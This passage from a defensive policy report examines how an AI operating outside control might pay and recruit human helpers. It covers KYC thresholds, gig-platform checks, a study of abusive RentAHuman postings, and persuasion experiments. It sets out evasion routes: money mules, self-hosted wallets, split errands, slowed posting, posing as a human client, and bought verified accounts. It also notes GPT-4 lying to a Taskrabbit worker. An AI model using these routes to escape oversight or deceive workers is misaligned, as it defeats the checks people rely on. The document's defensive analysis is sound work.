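| US: suspicious-activity report by a bank | $5,000, if suspicious | no | no |
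| US: suspicious-activity report by a money transmitter, including most crypto exchanges | $2,000, if suspicious | no | yes, if suspicious |
| US: travel rule | $3,000 | no | no |
| EU: identity data with a crypto transfer | any amount, if a firm takes part | yes | yes |
| EU: check on who controls a self-hosted wallet | above €1,000 | no | yes |
| EU from July 2027: customer check for a one-off crypto transaction | €1,000 | no | yes |
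| EU from July 2027: customer check for most other one-off transactions | €10,000 | no | no |

Only the European rule on crypto data applies to each $25 payment, and it creates a record of the payment without flagging it as suspicious. An American money transmitter has to add related payments together, so 80 payments of $25 would reach its $2,000 reporting threshold, but it would have to report them only if something about them had already made it suspicious. A bank may report smaller sums voluntarily.

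Lower thresholds would have made little difference. The abandoned $250 plan would have covered a cross-border transfer of $2,500 but none of the payments to helpers. Even the strictest American cash rule of recent years, a 2025 order described by BDO, would not have covered them. It required cash-handling firms in parts of California and Texas to report transactions of $200 or more, eight times what one helper would receive. FinCEN later raised the threshold to $1,000.

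A bank must identify every new customer when they open an account, however little money will pass through it. For an AI that pays its recruits small sums, this check is a far more serious obstacle than any rule that applies only above a certain amount.

Monitoring could still pick out the pattern of 100 equal payments to strangers, but firms that run surveys, refund customers or hire couriers produce the same pattern. Suppose a payment company has 200,000 clients that make such payments, and 20 of them are AIs recruiting helpers. A rule that flags 90% of the AIs and wrongly flags 2% of the other clients would produce 18 correct alerts and about 4,000 false ones. Staff would have to investigate more than 200 honest businesses for every AI they found. The pattern becomes much more useful once a helper has reported a strange job, because investigators can then start from that helper's payment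 and look for others from the same account.

### Could an AI pass the check by itself?

The best-known test of this is now an old one, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. It measured the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet: getting its own model weights (the files that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of what it had gained. Its 20 groups of tasks ran in a sealed-off environment, with outside services simulated where possible. In one group, the model had to produce a selfie and a matching picture of a made-up identity card that would fool a simple KYC system.

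The researchers tested seven leading models. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded at least half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All seven failed the KYC task completely, often because they drew a crude card from simple shapes. The institute concluded that an AI would have great difficulty accessing the traditional financial system without human help.

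It also predicted that this would soon change, because better image generators had appeared after the test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models' average success rate across its replication tasks was about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. That average does not show how a model would do against a real bank, which might check a document against government records or ask to see the customer in person. But the failures of early 2025 are no longer a good reason to think that an AI could not forge a convincing picture.

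Criminals already use such forgeries on people. FATF describes recent cases in which attackers used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to recruit victims for fake jobs, then stole more than $1 million in cryptocurrency from them. Criminals can use the same technology against a bank's software, which may be harder to fool than a job applicant.

METR, the evaluation group that grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test, studied whether AI agents outside anyone's control could earn enough money, and turn it into enough computing power, to multiply on a large scale. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) found no decisive barrier. They estimated that agents that captured 5% of a common kind of email fraud against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They expected agents could probably get round basic identity checks when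 buying computer chips.

This was an argument about future agents rather than an experiment, and the 5% is an assumption. But an AI that earned even a ten-thousandth of such an income would have tens of thousands of dollars, enough to pay more than 100 helpers $25 each. An earlier forum post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, named freelance work as another possible source of income, and an AI would not need to do much of it to earn the $2,500 that 100 helpers would cost.

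Defenders have a better chance of stopping an AI's large purchases than the small wages it pays helpers. An AI that wants thousands of advanced chips must go through a fairly small number of sellers and data centres, each with a reason to ask who the buyer is, whereas anyone with a phone can receive $25. METR's conclusions about computing power therefore don't show whether identity checks can limit recruitment, which is probably harder to stop.

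### Ways around the check

A recruiting AI can avoid verification by using the account of someone who has already passed it, such as a sponsor or a money mule. Mules are easy to find. In 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that police forces and banks had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters in a few months. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 25 firms had closed the accounts of 194,084 suspected mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms had entered only 37% of these people in the national fraud database, so many could have tried again at another bank.

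Those numbers include only the mules whom banks caught, and nobody knows how many they missed. Still, they show that criminals persuade very large numbers of people to lend out their accounts. An AI could make the same offer and solve its payment problem by recruiting one helper, but that person could be identified and frightened into talking.

Direct payments between self-hosted wallets avoid the check, which FATF calls a structural gap. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these payments, 58 considered it high, yet only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected data on how common they are. States that recruit saboteurs online have also paid them in cryptocurrency.

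But most helpers want to spend their pay on rent and food. When they convert it to ordinary money, the exchange usually checks their identity, though too late to stop the AI from paying them. Most blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers, are public, so an investigator who learns the AI's wallet address from one helper can see which other wallets the AI paid, and may be able to get the owners' names from exchanges.

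Freezing funds can also work, though not for long against a well-organised opponent. FATF reports that a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million belonging to a Cambodia-based financial conglomerate, which then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

An AI could also compensate people with a gift card, a subscription or its own work. For example, a student might collect a parcel in return for software the AI has written. Financial firms don't see these exchanges, so only the task or the person who accepts it can be checked.

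Authorities recover very little criminal money, according to official estimates. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that authorities in the EU froze 2.2% of criminal money between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks* repeats FATF's 2025 finding that authorities had recovered 3.8% of the $1.46 billion that North Korea stole from the exchange Bybit.

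The estimates measure recovered money as a share of a total that nobody can count directly. They leave out every criminal who failed to open an account or never tried, so they don't show that KYC checks miss 98% or 99% of attempts. They do suggest that the authorities rarely recover money once it is moving, which is another reason for defenders to focus on checking clients when they first ask for an account.

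### Payment systems for agents

AI agents increasingly shop and pay on their owners' behalf, and payment companies have begun to build systems for them. Firms and researchers propose that agents carry proof of who they act for and what they may do, an idea called "know your agent" by analogy with KYC ("know your customer"). Such a system helps defenders most if it links each payment to a person who must answer for it.

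Card-based payment systems for AI agents largely link each agent to a verified person. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them a token linked to a cardholder's account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds signed digital records called mandates. The agent's owner signs the exact purchase if present, or otherwise signs instructions in advance, such as what to buy and how much to spend, which the agent must follow. The card issuer has already verified the owner's identity, and the mandate is evidence of what the owner agreed to.

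A signed spending mandate would help most against an AI that exceeds its instructions. If a small firm authorized its agent to spend up to $200 on office supplies, the agent could not use that mandate to pay a stranger to photograph a rival's order book. The firm could also require its approval the first time an agent pays a new individual. Neither measure would stop a sponsor who wants the agent to recruit people, but the sponsor's signature would be on record.

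Cryptocurrency systems can let an agent pay without identifying its owner. With x402, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent sends stablecoins, and the website delivers what was requested. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller. If its wallet is self-hosted, the payment proves only that the sender controls the wallet.

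*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link an agent to its owner that does not depend on the method of payment. The proposal would extend the systems people already use to log in to websites, so that an agent could present one credential for its owner, another for itself and a third that sets out what the owner has allowed it to do. A hiring site could refuse a client that did not present all three.

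An agent can evade all these schemes by not identifying itself as an agent. A recruiting AI that logs in as an ordinary customer, with a person's password and card, is never subject to the agent checks. Labels therefore make honest agents easier to trust but don't help platforms spot dishonest ones. To close this gap, platforms would have to demand proof of a responsible person from every client, human or not, which would make "know your agent" the same as KYC for everyone who hires.

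### People without papers, and privacy

Stricter checks would also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and that 1.3 billion adults have no account at a bank or mobile-money provider. Small paid tasks may be one of the few sources of income for a refugee or a homeless worker. Requiring a passport for every $25 payment would certainly harm these workers, even though it might not hinder an AI.

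Identity rules also reduce privacy. Coin Center, an American group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, argued that a $250 threshold would have placed many ordinary people's everyday payments under surveillance, and that regulators had not seriously weighed this, according to 品傳媒. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened company registers' information on owners to the general public, because it intruded too far on the owners' private lives.

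Collecting more identity documents also gives criminals more to steal. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff for customers' details, including images of identity documents. An AI that lacks an identity could use these images, so every new store of passports slightly weakens the checks that rely on them. The EU's regulation on transfers also recognises the risk that overly strict identification drives payments underground, where nobody keeps a record.

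Payment firms can avoid much of this harm by checking the client more closely than the helper. The helper who receives $25 is usually the poorer party, and knowing their name does little to prevent the recruitment. A client who pays dozens of strangers is in effect an employer and can reasonably be asked for a verified name. A payment firm could let people receive small sums with little proof of identity and require the full check, including beneficial owners, from any client that pays more than a handful of new people in a month. Some informal employers would find this a burden, and an AI with a sponsor or a mule would still get through. But because the rule counts the people paid instead of the dollars, it would apply to the 100 payments of $25 that the present thresholds miss.

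## Checking who hires and what they post: gig platforms and job boards

A hiring platform can check clients before they reach any workers. It can also read the job posting, which the bank handling the payment usually cannot. The two checks catch different cases. A sponsor with a genuine passport can still hire someone to follow his former wife if the platform only verifies clients. If it only screens postings, an AI with no legal identity can still hire someone to collect a box, because that is an ordinary errand.

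### What six platforms ask of clients and workers

Gig platforms, where clients pay people for single jobs, have long had reason to vet workers because they often send strangers into private homes. Impostors who take remote jobs, including North Koreans, have given them another reason. Some gig platforms also run a lighter check on clients, but job boards do not.

| Platform | What the client must show | What the worker must show |
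|---|---|---|
| Upwork | government ID, selfie or video call, phone number or location, when Upwork asks | much the same, often on joining |
| Fiverr | a code sent by email, or a Google, Apple or Facebook login; sometimes a phone number | phone number; often government ID and a selfie |
| Taskrabbit | name and contact details | identity check; in the US, also a criminal-record check |
| Indeed | email and two-step login; business documents, ID or phone number if asked | sometimes a phone number; an ID and selfie check also exists |
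| LinkedIn | an account; proof of workplace from members who list a recruiting job | an account; verification is optional |
| RentAHuman | for an AI agent, a name and an email address | verification is optional, and clients can see who has it |

The difference between how platforms check clients and how they check workers is clearest on Fiverr and Taskrabbit. Every new Fiverr account is a client account, and its holder can place an order after entering a code sent by email. According to Fiverr's *Phone verification*, clients who joined by email must also confirm a phone number before messaging anyone, and internet phone numbers don't count. This would hold up an AI without a SIM card, but clients who log in through Google, Apple or Facebook don't need a number. Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* says the company may keep freelancers' offers out of its catalogue until they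 photograph a government ID and take a selfie.

Taskrabbit's *Identity Verification Process* says that the company checks the identity of everyone who registers as a worker, and its *Overview of Trust and Safety* describes a criminal-record check for American workers. Taskrabbit's privacy policy allows such checks on any user, but the company requires them for joining only from workers. With clients, it relies more on liability. Its terms of service hold account holders responsible for everything that happens under their password, even without their permission (Taskrabbit, 2024). If an AI agent booked a job against its owner's instructions, the owner would therefore be responsible, but Taskrabbit would have to be able to find the owner.

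Upwork can demand the same evidence from clients as from freelancers, but it chooses when to ask. Once asked, a client has seven days to comply before Upwork may put the account on hold. An AI might get a short errand done before the first check is due. Upwork lists joining the site as one occasion for checking freelancers, and those who don't complete the check can't bid for jobs or withdraw their earnings.

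Job boards have more reason to worry about the client, because a fake employer can collect the personal details of everyone who applies. Indeed's terms (2023) allow it to require identity checks from employers. Augusta, whose software posts jobs on Indeed, tells its customers that Indeed may also ask for business documents before an advertisement goes live. Indeed's *Phone Verification Issues* suggests that job seekers may need only a working phone number. However, Persona, an identity-checking firm, also runs an ID and selfie check for Indeed users, partly to deter bots. LinkedIn lets members verify their identity or workplace, and since 2025 it has required proof of workplace from people who add a recruiting job to their profile. These checks would stop an invented employer more often than a real one whose agent is misbehaving. Luna's listings, for instance, were backed by a real company's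 documents.

RentAHuman demands the least from clients because its founders, Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani, built it for AI agents. They launched it in February 2026, and within weeks it had about 590,000 workers for 11,300 postings (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. An agent can connect through an API, which lets programs send instructions to a service, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models tools.

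According to the site's instructions, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can register with a name and an email address and needs no human operator. Each agent gets a cryptographic key as its identity. The key proves that two messages came from the same holder but not who the holder is, and one agent can create several keys and switch between them.

Standard accounts pay through the payment company Stripe before the work starts, so someone has to supply a card. The card issuer is therefore usually the first party to have verified the cardholder's name. But API Evangelist, a site that profiles software interfaces, reported in July 2026 that clients could also pay in stablecoins. If RentAHuman accepts these from a self-hosted wallet without further questions, an AI could register and hire a worker without showing anyone an identity document.

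A marketplace for agents could be stricter and approve each client by hand. A similar service in Russia does this, usually within a day, according to Glama's *RentHuman MCP Server*. Manual approval slows an AI down, but stops it only if the reviewer asks for something the AI cannot invent.

### Which laws reach the client

Laws that make platforms verify their users mostly protect buyers from dishonest sellers. On a hiring site the worker is the seller, so these laws cover workers but not clients. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to establish who their traders are. Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information* applies this to freelancers, but a freelancer who declares that Fiverr is not their main job can complete the procedure with a phone number and a security question. The American INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, covers high-volume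 sellers of goods, not people who hire.

A few laws require clients to identify themselves. New York State requires anyone who hires a freelancer for $800 or more to sign a contract that includes the client's name and postal address. California has a similar rule for many professional services worth $250 or more. But nobody has to verify the name or address, and a $25 errand falls below both thresholds.

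When an AI agent hires someone, it is unclear who the client is. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. A legislature could settle this by making the platform liable for wages whenever it cannot name the account's owner. Platforms would then have a financial reason to identify account owners, even if they had no concerns about AI.

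### 303 postings on RentAHuman

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied what clients of such a site ask for. They collected the 303 postings that RentAHuman showed publicly on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after it opened.

RentAHuman's server records how each client connects. It recorded 204 postings through ordinary web pages, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP are programmatic channels, so software submitted at least 99 postings, or about a third. The true number could be higher, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like any other visitor.

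Workers could not see any of this. The field for client type was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. RentAHuman could have warned workers by displaying information its server already had.

Two coders independently read every posting and marked those relevant to security. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86. They then sorted the marked postings into six classes of abuse.

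| Class of abuse | Postings | What a client asked for | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | new email accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | someone to attend job interviews under another person's profile | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | photographs with location data, or phone calls to an institution | $10 |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | hundreds of people to follow an account | $1 |
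| Login codes | 1 | help with one-time passwords | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | registration at a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check | $4 |

Mehta and Deshkumar also report a median price of $25 per worker. This is the median for all postings, including harmless ones, after they excluded two joke postings priced at about a million dollars. Their abstract reads as though it were the price of the abusive postings alone.

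The fraud classes contain plain wrongdoing, but several reconnaissance jobs look innocent. Seven came from an automated system called GroundAssist, which paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. An agent under the name Clawdia posted a job to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar included such jobs because the same request could also help a burglar or a stalker. One job came closer to that kind of use, since the worker had to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

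### Was an AI behind them?

A person can write a short program that submits jobs, so jobs that arrive through a programmatic channel weren't necessarily chosen by an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation and found three.

The first was speed. The median gap between successive postings was 240 seconds in the programmatic channels and 2,021 seconds (about 34 minutes) on the web. One MCP account posted 20 jobs under three names, including Claude, with a median gap of 28 seconds.

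Software that compared the titles of all the postings found 55 clusters of near-duplicates, and some programmatic accounts had reused one template many times.

The last and most telling sign was that some postings told workers to send their results to an address that, on any computer, refers to that same computer. Such an address works for a program on the client's machine but not for a worker elsewhere, so probably nobody had read these postings before they went out.

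These signs show that software wrote or submitted many of the postings, but not whether a person had decided what to ask for. A fraudster who wants 100 email accounts would also use a script. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of malicious people and only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their owners intended. Their best candidate for such an agent is an account called Cursor Agent, which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. The programmer may have told the agent to hire people, or may not have known it was doing so.

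Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 programmatic jobs, and more than half of all the postings date from the site's first week. The sample therefore describes the habits of a few early users. It is evidence that AI clients can misuse such sites, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do so today.

### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether a simple screen could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules, most of which look for wording:

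- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- payment or contact outside the platform
- help with login codes
- confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at a low price
- paid follows on social media

Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and the researchers judged all but one of these abusive. The rule for many low-paid openings flagged 35 postings, including the one false positive. The rule for contact outside the platform flagged 18. Fraudsters often move a conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, where the platform can't read it.

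This shows that RentAHuman could have removed blatant fraud at almost no cost. But it overstates how well such rules would do elsewhere, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. They argue that this order prevents circularity, but while it kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, it didn't keep the labels from influencing the rules. The rule for account creation flagged exactly the eight cases of account fraud, and the rule for follows flagged exactly the five cases of social-media manipulation. The rules also influenced the labels in two borderline cases, where the researchers reviewed postings that the rules had flagged and then counted them as abuse. A fair test would apply the finished rules to postings from a later month.

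The study's numbers are also inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 cases, but the test of the rules includes 51. The rule for many cheap places alone produced 34 correct flags. Five of the 35 classified cases offered only a single place, so at least four of the correct flags must be for cases outside the six classes. Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference.

The study also reports that 295 of the 303 postings were filled or partly filled, although its own list shows 168 still open and 50 cancelled. The 295 is probably the number of places filled, out of 12,049 on offer, but that would be 2.4%, not the 0.8% given elsewhere. The total number of applications appears as both 50,953 and 29,953. The study is therefore good evidence of what clients requested but weak evidence of what workers did for them.

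### Rare harm and false alarms

About one in six postings on RentAHuman was abusive, according to [51]. When abuse is that common, even a rough screen looks very accurate. Large platforms looking for jobs posted by a dangerous AI would be searching for something much rarer, so a larger share of the postings the same screen flagged would be false alarms.

A hypothetical platform has 10 million postings, 100 of them harmful. Its screening tool catches 90% of the harmful postings and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will find 90 of the 100 but also flag about 100,000 harmless postings, so only one alert in about 1,100 is correct. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's working time. The reviewer would also have to stay attentive through more than a thousand false alarms for each real case.

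The same screen on a site like the early RentAHuman, with 51 abusive postings among 303, would produce about 46 correct alerts and two or three false ones. The results differ only because the share of harmful postings is different.

Mehta and Deshkumar's rules wrongly flagged one of 252 harmless postings, a rate of 0.4%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to about 2%. On 10 million postings, that would mean between 1,000 false alarms, which reviewers could manage, and more than 200,000, which would make the queue useless. Mehta and Deshkumar also didn't count flagged postings that were obvious spam or tests as false positives, so reviewers would see more pointless alerts than the 0.4% rate implies.

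A platform can shorten the review queue by combining the two checks. Suppose that 500,000 of the 10 million postings come from clients with no verified identity, and that these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If reviewers look only at alerts from this group, they get 72 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alert in 70 is correct. They would miss the 20 harmful postings from verified clients, who may be sponsors or people lending their names. A platform could catch some of those by reviewing verified clients' postings only when the job is plainly dangerous.

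### Which signals survive an adversary

Screening for AI-written postings would fail even with a perfect detector, because honest employers use AI too. Indeed and LinkedIn have both offered employers tools that draft job advertisements. If half of the 10 million postings contained AI-written text, the detector would flag five million, most of them from honest employers. It would also miss a human fraudster who writes his own advertisements. Real detectors also make mistakes, and an AI can evade them by copying an old advertisement written by a human.

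Posting behaviour is a somewhat better guide. People rarely post 20 jobs half a minute apart, day and night. But a retailer hiring people to check 500 shopfronts posts the same way, and an AI can get around a speed limit by posting more slowly. The delay matters little unless its plan is urgent. Limits on how many jobs an account may post still help, because they restrict how much a new client can do before anyone has looked at it.

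An account's history is harder to fake. A platform can check the account's age, how many names and payment cards it has used, whether it paid earlier workers, and whether it shares a device or wallet with a banned account. An AI could still build a good record through months of harmless errands, buy an account, or pay someone to open one. Mehta and Deshkumar found clients offering $12 to $15 for a new email account and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. The $150 offer drew 35 applications, though nobody knows how many applicants would have supplied an account.

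Some services openly advertise such work. Socket, a software-security company, lists a tool for AI agents that includes account creation and phone verification among its categories. The tool encrypts the resulting passwords so that even the service cannot read them.

The task is the signal that an AI can change least, because the AI needs it done. It can rephrase "open a bank account in your name and give me the login" in many ways, but the worker must eventually understand the request. A platform should check what the worker would have to do or hand over, such as a login, an identity document, access to a building or information about a private person. Honest jobs rarely involve these requests, and a human criminal could also do harm with them, so reviewers don't have to decide whether the client is an AI.

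### Errands that look harmless on their own

A client can evade a check on a task by splitting the task into several jobs. JURIST's commentary describes someone who wants to know a person's daily movements and uses an agent to hire the workers. The agent posts one job to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph a second address in the afternoon, and a third to write down which car is parked outside a house at night. Each worker does a small, dull job for a stranger, and only the agent and whoever instructed it can put the answers together.

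Criminals have always been able to do this, but they had to find and manage each person themselves. An agent can write hundreds of small jobs in minutes and spread them over several sites, so each platform would hold only some of the pieces. MCP Playground, a catalogue of tools for agents, lists one that sends tasks to RentAHuman, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and other services through a single interface.

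A client can make a job harder to detect by splitting it into small tasks. Suppose a screen has a 90% chance of flagging the whole job but only a 2% chance of flagging each of ten pieces. If the chances are independent, the screen flags at least one piece about 18% of the time. Even then, the reviewer sees only a request to photograph a house, with no reason to connect it to the other nine tasks.

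To catch a divided task, a platform has to compare jobs. It could search for separate postings that concern the same private address, person or small company, especially if they come from new accounts or share a source of payment. This would work well against the stalker, whose errands all concern one victim, but less well against an AI that needs a storage unit rented, crates delivered and machines plugged in, since those jobs might have only the unit's address in common. Comparing jobs across platforms would catch more, but rival companies would have to share details of their clients and of the private people the jobs mention.

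Splitting a job into errands also creates problems for the AI. With ten errands, any of the ten workers may be late, get the address wrong or become curious, and someone has to combine their results. Some tasks can't be divided, such as signing a lease or walking through a guarded door. A platform could reasonably review those most carefully.

### Duties to disclose an AI

Lawmakers have begun to require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. If such rules worked, many people who would otherwise help an AI unknowingly could refuse, or at least be alert.

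Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty falls on the system's provider, so it isn't aimed mainly at a client who sets up an agent to write to workers. But another part of the article applies to those who use AI to make deepfakes, which would cover an interviewer whose face is a copy of a real manager's.

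The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI to disclose itself, but some states have passed narrower ones. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale of goods or services. A worker who accepts an errand is selling a service, so an AI client that poses as human could fall under this law, although its drafters seem to have been thinking of shoppers. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires notice when a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer in trade. A hired courier might not count as a consumer in either state.

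An Illinois law comes closest to covering AI systems that hire people for tasks. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell people when they use AI in recruitment or other employment decisions. Because the rule concerns employment, it would help a job applicant more than someone paid for a single task, such as photographing a shopfront.

All these duties work only if a company fears a fine. They can affect agents like Luna, whose operator is known and could instruct it to identify itself as an AI. An AI without a sponsor has no such reason to comply, and requiring an AI to answer when asked does little good if the model lies, as GPT-4 did to the Taskrabbit worker in 2023. Platforms can do better by using their own records to label jobs that arrived through an API or MCP, whatever the client claims. Agents that use a browser would still escape the label, so workers would have to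 understand that an unlabelled posting may also come from an AI.

### What a proof of personhood would show

A proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing who. The best-known scheme, World, photographs people's irises with a special device and issues each person one credential. A hiring platform could require such a proof from every client without learning their names.

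The proof would show only that a living person once obtained the credential and, if the scheme works, doesn't hold a second one. Someone or something else could be at the keyboard now, and the credential's owner may not have written the posting or know what the job is for. Someone could give the credential to their agent for honest reasons, or sell it to a recruiting AI. The prices that clients offered for verified accounts on RentAHuman might tempt many people to sell.

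The limit of one credential per person is still valuable. An AI that wants 50 client accounts would need 50 people to lend it their credentials, any of whom might tell someone, whereas today it needs only 50 email addresses. A platform that banned a credential would also ban its owner for good, so the AI would have to find a new lender each time. The limit would hamper an AI that divides its errands among many accounts or invents several people who agree with each other. It would not stop an AI that needs only one account and knows one person willing to lend a credential.

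An anonymous proof of personhood also leaves investigators without a name, so platforms that mainly want to hold someone responsible for harm would do better with an ordinary identity check. Platforms that mainly want to limit the number of accounts could use the anonymous proof and collect less personal data.

AI developers could also check who operates an agent before it reaches any hiring site. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes such checks on users of its models. But only the user, the checking firm and Anthropic see the results unless the law requires otherwise, so a hiring site cannot look them up. The check also wouldn't cover an AI running on stolen servers, or one built on a model that anybody can download.

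### Costs to workers and to honest clients

All 100,000 false alarms in the example are for legitimate jobs. If the platform holds each flagged posting until a reviewer reads it, honest clients wait, workers lose pay, and short errands may no longer be worth posting. Flagging jobs without blocking them disrupts honest work less but also gives less protection. Platforms could hold only the jobs that ask for something dangerous and let the rest go ahead while reviewers check them.

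Screening workers by nationality does particular harm. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to join RentAHuman from Iran and got a message saying its jobs were not available in his country. He argues that automated compliance checks block far more people than sanctions law requires, and that these people often have the fewest other ways to earn foreign income. Such a filter does little to stop an AI client, which can hire in any country the site still serves.

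Identity checks also have drawbacks for the people being checked. Fiverr charges some new freelancers a fee for the check. Upwork deletes its copy of an ID after 30 days, but the firm that does the checking may keep the document for a year and the selfie for three years.

Honest AI-run hiring deserves some protection too. Sazabi's *RentAHuman* describes a commercial agent that can find workers, post jobs and release payment. It has a switch that makes it read-only, which an owner could leave on until a job needs approval. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that agents need a person's consent for high-risk jobs, and that platforms require it when a posting exceeds a limit on price or number of places. These rules would barely affect a shop that uses an agent to have its own displays checked. A total ban on agents would hurt that shop, while dishonest clients would switch to web browsers and pose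 as people.

If platforms made clients deposit the money before any worker could see the task, workers would be surer of getting paid, and an AI would first have to produce a working card or wallet. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. An AI that gets work done this way never has to pass a payment check. Of 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Those clients may also have got free work, or they may have closed jobs that nobody did.

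## Detecting campaigns that win supporters for an AI

A person who helps an AI out of conviction or affection may never use a hiring platform or receive a payment, so the checks described so far would miss them. Defenders instead have to look for attempts at persuasion, or prepare the people an AI might approach. How worried they should be depends on how much an AI can change what people think and, above all, what they do.

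### How far a conversation changes opinions

The largest experiments come from researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and several other universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, moved participants' opinions about 12 points further than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

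Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims when they did so. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, so keeping personal data from an AI would probably offer little protection, at least in a short political discussion.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, as large as that of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies therefore can't stop other people from using persuasive AI.

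In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

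AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A platform could impose similar limits on unfamiliar accounts, but the AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points under those limits.

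When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed a supporter's lasting commitment would probably have to keep talking to them, and each conversation would give someone another chance to notice the campaign.

### From opinion to action

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had an AI model urge each participant in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

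The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Facts about the issue were effective at changing opinions, but they produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tried in the second experiment.

AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it prompted action mainly among existing supporters. An AI looking for helpers would therefore do better to find sympathisers than to convert other people. Defenders should watch communities whose members already feel strongly about AI systems, even if the wider public is unmoved.

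AI was also better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

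These acts were small and lawful, and the participants were paid. The experiments did not test whether an AI could talk someone into renting a server for it or lying to an employer. In the petition study, commitment escalation, which gets people to agree to small steps before larger ones, raised signing by 20.6 points. An AI could plausibly use this strategy to lead someone from a signature to a serious favour, but this is unproven.

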